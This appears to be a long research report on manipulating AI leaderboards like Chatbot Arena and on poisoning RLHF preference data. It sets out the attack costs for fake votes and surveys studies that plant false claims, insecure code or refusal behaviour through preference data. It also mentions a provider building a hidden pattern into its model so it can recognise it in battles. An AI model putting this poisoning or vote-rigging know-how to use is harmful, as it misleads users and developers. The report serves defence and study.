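Requiring a login ties each account to something that is hard to obtain in bulk, such as a phone number or an established social media profile. Most honest visitors already have one, so the extra work falls mainly on people who need hundreds. Huang, Nasr and colleagues consider a login requirement the most effective way to raise the price of an account in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They also warn that people may behave differently when they are not anonymous. Some would probably stop voting, and the ranking would then reflect the preferences of those who remained.

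Requiring logins achieves little if one account can vote without limit, so the platform also needs to cap each account's activity. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the cap on ordinary users' behaviour, for example the median number of battles per user. A cap at the median would be strict, since up to half of honest users would reach it and the most active ones would lose most of their votes.

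A daily cap on battles per account works best against an attacker with a deadline, such as a bettor. If an attack needs 45,000 battles and each account may enter ten a day, an attacker who must finish in one day needs 4,500 accounts, but one who can spread the work over 30 days needs only 150.

The platform can also limit votes by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Min and colleagues write that daily limits could effectively stop an attacker who votes only when the favoured model appears. They tested several defences against their own method, in which the attacker votes in every battle, and concluded that platforms need stronger ones. Limits by address also affect honest people who share a connection, such as students on a university network, while an attacker can rent access to many addresses.

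### Detecting unusual voters

Instead of limiting everyone, a platform can look for accounts whose choices differ from the crowd's. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a test that uses an account's votes and the preferences of ordinary users, estimated from past data:

- For each of the account's votes, find the probability that an ordinary user would have made the same choice.
- Multiply these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole record.
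- Simulate many ordinary users and find the share whose records are at least as unlikely. This share is the p-value.
- Flag the account if the p-value is below 1%.

The test works well against someone promoting a weak model. If a model normally wins 20% of its battles, an ordinary voter would choose it in three out of three battles only 0.8% of the time, so three such votes are enough to flag an account.

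The test is much less useful when an attacker promotes a model near the top. If a model normally wins 60% of its battles, a voter who always chooses it makes the more likely choice every time. This is the most probable voting record, so the test never flags it. The platform could instead count how often each account favours one particular model. An ordinary voter would choose this model ten times out of ten only 0.6% of the time, but the platform would need ten battles with the model from the same account. Since the average person casts only 3.5 votes, an attacker could spread the false votes over many accounts without looking unusual.

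The attacker also has to decide what to do in the many battles where the favoured model does not appear. Abstaining every time leaves a conspicuous record of battles without votes. In simulations, the test could identify attackers who voted at random in these battles, because they often chose weak models over strong ones. Attackers who voted according to the public ranking easily avoided detection.

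Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest that the platform add a little random noise to each score before publishing it and keep the true scores secret. An attacker who follows the published ranking will then cast votes that fit the noisy scores better than the true ones, and the platform flags accounts for which this difference is large. More noise made attackers easier to catch in the researchers' simulations, but it also moved more models out of their correct places in the published ranking.

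The noise would make the ranking much less reliable on a board where neighbouring models near the top are about two points apart. If the noise had a standard deviation of only five points, two such neighbours would appear in the wrong order nearly 40% of the time. Arena also regularly releases part of its votes so that outsiders can audit the ranking. This would weaken the defence, because an attacker could use the data to calculate more accurate scores.

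Any detection threshold also flags honest people. A 1% threshold would flag up to about 4,800 of the 477,322 users in Chatbot Arena's voting record, even if every user were honest and shared the crowd's preferences. People with unusual tastes or specialised questions would be more likely to be flagged, and discarding their votes would make users appear to agree more than they do.

Signs of fakery can also change as fakers adapt. On Yelp, longer reviews were less likely to be filtered, but the reviews Amazon deleted were longer and had more photographs than those it kept. Amazon sellers had asked for detailed reviews because those looked more genuine. On TripAdvisor, Mayzlin and colleagues found weaker traces of manipulation in reviews from accounts that had posted only once than in all reviews together, although posting only once is an obvious warning sign. Such accounts wrote 23% of the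 reviews. The smaller sample may explain this result, but skilled fakers may also have avoided new accounts.

### Votes that gain weight with a record

A new account does less harm if its votes count for little until they have proved useful. The influence limiter, an algorithm Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007, does this for systems that recommend films, books or articles by combining users' ratings. Their later letter, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarises the algorithm.

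The algorithm tracks how each rating changes the system's prediction of whether a particular person, or a group that receives the same recommendations, will like an item. When that person later rates the item, the system can calculate whether the earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. A rater gains credit for improvements and loses it for damage. The algorithm then limits the rater's influence on the next item so that

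possible damage ≤ credit earned so far + c/n

Here n is the number of false accounts the system should withstand, and c is the most damage they should be able to do in total. Suppose the limit is one unit of damage from 10,000 false accounts. Each new account then starts with an allowance of 0.0001 units. An account whose ratings have improved predictions by a total of 0.05 units may risk 0.0501 units on the next item.

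An attacker can earn credit by rating honestly and then use it to give false ratings. But the damage mostly cancels the earlier improvement, and each account's net damage never exceeds c/n, so 10,000 accounts together cannot do more than one unit of net damage. This bound holds however few honest raters there are. However, it covers only the immediate effect of each rating, not how a false rating might distort later predictions.

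The drawback is that the system largely ignores honest newcomers' ratings at first. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). If c is one unit, protecting against 100 million false accounts instead of 10,000 only doubles this limit. They also prove that any equally robust system must lose information at about the same rate in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell a well-informed person from someone guessing at random. No useful system can therefore withstand an unlimited number of false accounts, since it would have to ignore everyone.

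This method would be difficult to use in an arena. Most visitors would leave before their votes counted for much, so a small group of regulars would largely determine the ranking. The platform would also need a way to tell which votes were helpful, because no later rating shows whether a vote between two answers was right. It could check whether an account's votes help predict those of verified users, but that would reward people for agreeing with verified users.

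*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a newer protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do and lets groups with incompatible tastes coexist. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once. This suits a system that advises people on whom to deal with, but a leaderboard has to combine everyone's preferences into a single ranking.

### Limits drawn from networks of trust

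False accounts are easy to create, but persuading real people to vouch for them is harder. Some systems therefore ask users whom they trust and treat each answer as a link that can carry a limited number of votes. A vote counts only if it can travel along these links to a trusted point in the network. If 1,000 false accounts have only five links to honest users, and each link can carry one vote, at most five of their votes count. Adding links among the false accounts doesn't raise that limit.

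SumUp, a system published in 2009, applied this idea to sites where users vote on content. Traupman describes an earlier scheme of the same type that effectively resisted false identities in a simulated file-sharing network, but adds that it requires a lot of computation. Traupman also cites a proof that an attacker can always use false identities to exploit a reputation system that treats accounts with the same pattern of links identically. The attacker can build a copy of the honest network, and the system cannot tell the two apart without a trusted starting point.

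Honest newcomers' votes don't count until someone vouches for them, and a large group of real people with few links to other users may have only some of its votes counted. On an arena, this would affect almost everyone, since visitors come to compare answers and have no reason to know one another. The platform could use links from a social network, but it would exclude people who do not use one and would learn far more about its voters than it needs to rank models.

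### When an attack pays

None of these defences can stop someone with enough money to hire real people. What they can do is change the price. An attack pays only if

votes needed × cost per vote < value of the higher rank

For a fake review on Amazon, He derives the equivalent condition from the seller's profit margin. A seller whose $25 product costs $15 to make spends about $19 on a fake review, including taxes and fees, and earns $8 on each genuine sale. The review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If the product cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1 extra sales, so faking is more attractive to sellers of cheaply made goods.

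For an arena, Huang, Nasr and colleagues divide the cost of an attack into three parts:

total cost = accounts × price per account + battles × cost per battle + cost of learning to recognise the model

The simulated attack on first place took 696 votes and 45,000 battles, plus $440 to learn to recognise the model. This example assumes that an account costs 50 cents and can enter ten battles, and that solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that separates people from bots, costs a fifth of a cent per battle.

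| Part of the attack | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 4,500 × $0.50 | $2,250 |
| CAPTCHAs | 45,000 × $0.002 | $90 |
| Recognising the model | One-time cost | $440 |
| Total | | $2,780 |

That is about $4 per vote. A bettor who expected to gain $10,000 from the change in rank would still profit, but not one who expected $2,000. If the platform detected and discarded half of the false votes, the attacker would need about twice as many accounts and battles, and the total cost would rise to $5,120.

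A stricter rule would make the attack far more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest ignoring or down-weighting votes on prompts that someone has already used. An attacker who recognises models from their answers to a few prepared prompts would then have to prepare a new prompt for every battle, at about $2.20 each. This would add $99,000 to the attack and bring its total cost to about $146 per vote. The rule would affect honest users' votes mainly when they asked common questions, such as a popular riddle.

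This rule does not help against a provider that promotes its own model. The provider can record every answer the model gives, or build in a hidden pattern it can recognise, so it needs no prepared prompts. It would still spend about $2,340 on accounts and CAPTCHAs, a trivial sum for a company whose sales may depend on its rank. Such a company would worry more about exposure. Mayzlin and colleagues give a similar reason for why hotel chains have fewer fake reviews, which is that a scandal at one hotel can damage the whole brand. A well-known AI company risks more damage to its reputation than an obscure one, and an anonymous bettor risks very little.

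Newly listed models remain cheap targets even under strict rules. In the earlier example of a model listed after 1,000 battles, an attacker could add 10 points by entering about 300 battles. At the assumed prices, accounts and CAPTCHAs would cost about $16, and preparing a new prompt for each battle would add $660. Requiring 3,000 honest votes before listing a model would roughly triple the number of false votes needed.

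### The law on fake reviews

Legal penalties add to the expected cost of an attack. The US Federal Trade Commission has long treated fake reviews as a deceptive practice. In February 2019 it brought a case, mentioned by He, against a weight-loss supplement company that had bought reviews on Amazon. In 2024 the commission adopted a rule specifically against fake reviews, which took effect that October. The rule forbids businesses to create, buy or sell reviews that misrepresent who wrote them or whether the writer used the product. Civil penalties can exceed $50,000 for each knowing violation.

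It is uncertain whether the rule covers votes on an arena. Its definition of a consumer review includes ratings without text, so the rule could plausibly apply to a company that paid for thousands of votes for its own model. The company could answer that arena voters compare two anonymous answers rather than review a named product, and that the site publishes a calculated score instead of individual votes. The commission could still argue that advertising a rank obtained this way deceives customers. The rule would be harder to apply to a private bettor with no connection to the model's provider, because it is directed at businesses.

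### What Arena says about its screening

According to Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Chatbot Arena already used Cloudflare's bot protection, rate limits on voting and some form of malicious-user detection in January 2025. They had warned the platform of the weakness in August 2024, and by January it was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA.

Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 mentions none of these measures. It covers the listing, testing and sampling of models in detail, but its only provision on manipulation is that the platform may adjust how often models appear "for leaderboard integrity". Arena may still be screening votes, and it has good reason to keep exact thresholds secret, since an attacker who knew them could stay just below them. But it could publish how many votes it discards each month and how long it takes to find them, which Amazon's record shows is just as important.

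## Copies and bulk submissions in preference data used for training

Developers use people's votes on pairs of answers to train chat models as well as to rank them. Someone who adds votes or copied answers to this data can influence what kinds of answers a model learns to give, and everyone who later uses the model may see the effect.

### How votes train a chat model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer collects preference data, in which each record contains a prompt, two answers and a person's choice between them. The developer uses these records to train a reward model, a neural network that scores an answer to a given prompt. The chat model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models this way, using preferences about both helpfulness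 and safety (*Llama 2*, 2023).

Most reward models use the same Bradley-Terry formula as a leaderboard, applied to answers instead of models, as Zhu, Tan and colleagues explain in *CHARM* (2025). An answer that scores one unit higher than another should win 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same formula to the chat model itself, so it needs no separate reward model.

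A leaderboard gives each model one strength, whereas a reward model calculates each score from the text of the answer. One comparison therefore also changes the scores of similar answers that nobody has compared. Several groups could try to exploit this:

- **Contributors of answers.** A company whose models write many of the answers can fill the data with its own style.
- **Annotators.** People hired to compare answers may favour a political view or a product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated annotators among the risks.
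- **Users.** Some developers train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ordinary use.

Annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, even if they only want the model to reflect their own tastes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes this incentive to the standard way of fitting a model to preference data, which works like a Borda count when annotators disagree.

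### Near-copies among the answers

Procaccia and colleagues call two answers approximate clones if they are very close by a chosen distance measure and every annotator values them almost equally. A training method is robust to such clones if adding one that is close enough to an answer already in the data barely changes any score. This is stricter than Tideman's independence of clones, which covers only the choice of winner.

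The standard fit does not meet it. In Procaccia and colleagues' example, 40% of annotators rank three answers a > b > c, 30% rank them c > a > b, and 30% rank them b > c > a. Choices are slightly random, so an annotator comparing two answers that are adjacent in their ranking picks the higher one 10 times in 11. Across all annotators, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. Someone then adds an exact copy of c.

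| Answer | Average win rate before the copy | After the copy, standard fit | After the copy, weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 53% | 51% | 53% |
| b | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| c | 47% | 48% | 47% |

These averages count each answer as winning half its comparisons with itself. The standard fit orders answers by average win rate, so b overtakes a even though no annotator has changed their mind. The copy of c raises b's average because b usually beats c, and lowers a's because a usually loses to c. A chat model trained on the new scores would favour b.

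In the earlier example of A, B and B', the near-copy had to be recognisably worse than the original to help it. Here an exact copy is enough because it helps a different answer. As before, the shift comes from real disagreement, so more votes would not undo it.

### Counting similar answers less

Procaccia and colleagues' solution treats every possible answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. Each answer in the data gets a weight equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The fit then weights each comparison by the product of its two answers' weights. Unusual answers therefore count for a lot, and near-copies split the weight of a single answer. The last column of the table assumes that a, b and c started with equal weights and that c and its copy now each have half of c's original weight.

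The guarantee holds when each annotator values nearby answers similarly and the data contains enough comparisons to show the true win rates. Adding one near-copy at distance ε from an existing answer then changes every score by at most a constant times √ε. Moving the near-copy four times closer halves this limit. The constant depends on which answers are already in the data, so the theorem gives no figure for the combined effect of thousands of near-copies.

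To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food. The same model played three kinds of annotator, whose tastes followed the pattern in the example. The researchers generated 1,000 preferences for one dataset, then another 1,000 for a second that also included descriptions focused on restaurants, a topic nearly identical to food. Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset, but art did in the second. Under the weighted fit, the scores of the three original topics barely changed.

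The result is encouraging because each answer appeared in only one comparison, far fewer than the theorem assumes. But the researchers chose tastes that would produce the problem, used one model for both the answers and the votes, and did not train a chat model. They acknowledge that the test does not show how common clones are in real data.

A vote shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly, and no weighting can fix this. Suppose everyone in one population values answer b 0.69 units above answer a. In another population, half the people value b 6.91 units above a, and the other half value it 0.69 units below. Answer b wins two thirds of the votes in both populations, but its average lead is 0.69 units in the first and 3.11 in the second. Procaccia and colleagues use pairs like this to prove that every training algorithm can miss the average by any amount, even with unlimited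 votes and only two kinds of annotator. A reward model may therefore estimate people's average preferences wrongly even if copies cannot distort it.

### Manipulating the distance between answers

The weighted fit needs a measure of distance, and an adversary who knows the measure can write answers to exploit it. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) criticise the weights for this reason in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. They warn that, in general, if a weighting treats near-identical items unequally, carefully made near-copies could take all the weight from the originals.

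An example from Procaccia and colleagues shows how uneven the weights of an answer and its near-copy can be. Three answers lie at corners of a square, and the one at the top right has a weight of 0.375. When a near-copy is added a tenth of the square's width to its left, the copy has a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. At a thousandth of the width, the original's weight would be only 0.00025, but an exact copy and the original would have equal weights.

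This does little harm while people value the two answers almost equally, because their combined weight changes only slightly. It can do more harm when people notice a difference that the distance measure doesn't capture. For example, adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. If the measure treated the two versions as near-copies, comparisons involving the altered version could count for much more than those involving the original. An adversary could also disguise copies with unusual wording so that each kept a large weight.

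Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose weights that stay nearly equal for near-identical items. A new near-copy then mainly affects the weights of its neighbours. They also prove that a weighting cannot have all three of the following properties:

- It treats items in symmetrical positions equally.
- It gives near-identical items similar weights.
- It keeps the total weight of each group steady as near-copies join.

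They give up the last of these. Their method removes the sudden jumps, but the user still has to supply a distance that matches what people care about.

### How much planted preferences change a model

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that earlier studies had shown that planted preference data can make a model less helpful, less truthful or easier to misuse. Many of those studies assumed that the attacker could write the training examples. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could only write prompts and rate the model's answers.

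Researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters on 2,000 examples of feedback, 10% of them planted to promote false claims about a fictional animal. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

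In a test with false financial news, 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In arena scores, honest votes on the same model gradually outweigh false ones, but ordinary feedback on unrelated subjects does little to contradict a planted claim, so a larger dataset gives less protection.

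The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers instead of choosing between two. The false claims about the animal and the news did not appear in its answers even when 40% of 5,000 examples were planted. They appeared in 16% of answers in a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were planted. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions after only 200 planted examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model can already do than to replace facts it has learned.

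The training method also matters. The figures above come from a method that learns from single ratings. With DPO, Hillel and colleagues report a rate of 11% on the two-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. They call this comparable, but it is far below 51%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between learning a preference and acting on it. Two models were trained with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs favoured answers hostile to AI. They learned the planted preference on nearly all of those pairs, but it carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts.

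These results concern narrow subjects. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses a more ambitious attacker, who adds preference pairs to make a model follow a chosen pattern of behaviour. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that misleading RLHF by adding preference pairs may require a large number of them. This is compatible with Hillel and colleagues' results, because changing a model's general behaviour is harder than changing its answer on an obscure subject.

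Someone who can reverse existing labels has more power than someone who can only add new ones. *SAFER* (2025) tested reward models after reversing 0.5% to 5% of their training labels. Reversing labels on safety-related examples sharply lowered the models' safety scores but barely changed their scores on ordinary conversation, so a developer who checked only conversational quality would not have noticed.

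### Whether filtering removes the harm

Filters work best when planted examples look unusual, but the available tests suggest that they often look ordinary. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) planted preferences between images and tried to find them using the reward model's scores. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs, the detectors caught at most 8.6% of the planted ones. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 100 planted, such a filter would remove 495 honest pairs and, at best, about nine planted ones.

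*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested a different filter on ordinary fine-tuning examples, 1% of which were planted to teach a model to refuse requests it should have answered. Discarding the half of the data that was hardest for the model to learn removed only 48% of the planted examples, about as many as discarding half at random, probably because the model could already refuse requests. Neither study used people's votes on text, so the figures are only a rough guide to how a filter would perform on arena data.

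Harmful feedback can also occur without an organised attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a model for an answer that broke its safety rules. A filter that looks for coordinated accounts would not flag this feedback.

Developers can also assess how reliable the people giving feedback are. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This should work well against careless users, but someone who wants to skew the data on one subject could still earn a high weight by judging honestly on all the others.

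Developers can train models on some tasks without human preferences. For example, a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, and a model can learn from the result. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this kind of training has no outside preference labels to corrupt, although it remains vulnerable if untrusted computers generate the answers. This training offers little help with tone or taste, for which developers rely on votes.

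### Training methods that remove the benefit of exaggeration

Another approach is to change how a developer combines preferences so that each annotator does best by reporting honestly. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators who each want the final model to suit their own tastes. They show that a single dishonest annotator can make an existing method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model for the group. In their example, the annotator exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

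A method is strategyproof if no annotator can expect to gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the average benefit that the best model would bring. The proof relies on a classic result in voting theory, that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two outcomes.

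They therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median across annotators for each feature of an answer. If five annotators value a feature at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3. If the last one reports 100 instead, the median is still 3, while the average rises from 3 to 22. The method then chooses the model that does best under cautious assumptions about the errors in these estimates. Some incentive to misreport remains because the estimates are uncertain, but the upper limit on that incentive halves when each annotator makes four times as many comparisons.

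The guarantee assumes that the developer knows which features matter and that each annotator is a separate person. Someone who controlled more than half of the accounts would control the median, so the developer would still need to check accounts. The guarantee also weakens when many people make only a few comparisons each. A paid panel could meet these conditions more easily than an arena, where voters in the 2024 record cast an average of 3.5 votes each.

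Payment can also encourage honesty. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying each annotator according to how closely their ranking agrees with that of another annotator chosen at random. It proves that, under a broad class of preference models, honest reporting brings the best distribution of payments if the other annotator is honest too. This gives a bored annotator a reason to concentrate, but it would not deter a company that valued influence over the model more than the fee.

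### From arena votes to reward models

Arena periodically publishes part of its data, and it shares conversations from private tests with providers "to help them improve their models". A provider that tests many similar variants will receive many similar answers, and the standard fit is vulnerable to this repetition if voters disagree.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, come closest to measuring how a skew in arena votes affects training. They looked for features of answers that predicted people's choices in seven preference datasets. Among Arena's users, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points after adjustment for length. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, annotators tended to prefer refusals when a request was violent or illegal.

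Movva and colleagues then relabelled the Arena examples in which this dislike of refusals favoured harmful answers. The safety score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose by 37% with no loss in general performance. A skew in the votes can therefore make a reward model measurably less safe, although this skew came from real voters' preferences rather than from copies or bulk voting.

Training can also magnify a skew. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined reward models' tendency to favor features such as unnecessary length. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. The study did not use Arena data specifically, but it suggests that a reward model may exaggerate a small bias in the votes it learns from.

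Arena scores can affect training even when the individual votes aren't used. Zhu and colleagues found that some reward models overrated the answers of particular chat models. They calculated how often these chat models should win according to their Arena scores, adjusted the reward model's scores to match, and retrained the reward model on the corrected preferences. This improved one reward model by 1.6 points on a standard test. A chat model trained using that reward model gained 2.4 points on a test of following instructions.

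The method assumes the Arena score is correct, and Zhu and colleagues did not test what happens when it is inflated. Inflation from luck alone would probably have little effect. The 13 points a provider could gain by picking the best of 27 equally good variants would raise the target win rate against an equal rival from 50% to 51.9%.

No published experiment appears to have added false votes or cloned models to arena data, trained a reward model on the result and measured the change. A rough calculation suggests that an attack on the leaderboard would have little effect on a reward model trained on a broad sample of votes. In the simulation described earlier, 696 false votes among about 1.7 million moved a model into first place. A release of 140,000 randomly chosen battles would include only about 57 of those false votes, spread over many subjects.

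A developer that trains on few battles would be more vulnerable to false votes. In *RSI Arena* (2026), an experiment on a different platform, AI agents tried to improve their own models using people's votes. Each agent received only 213 to 276 battles, so about 25 false votes would have made up a tenth of its data.
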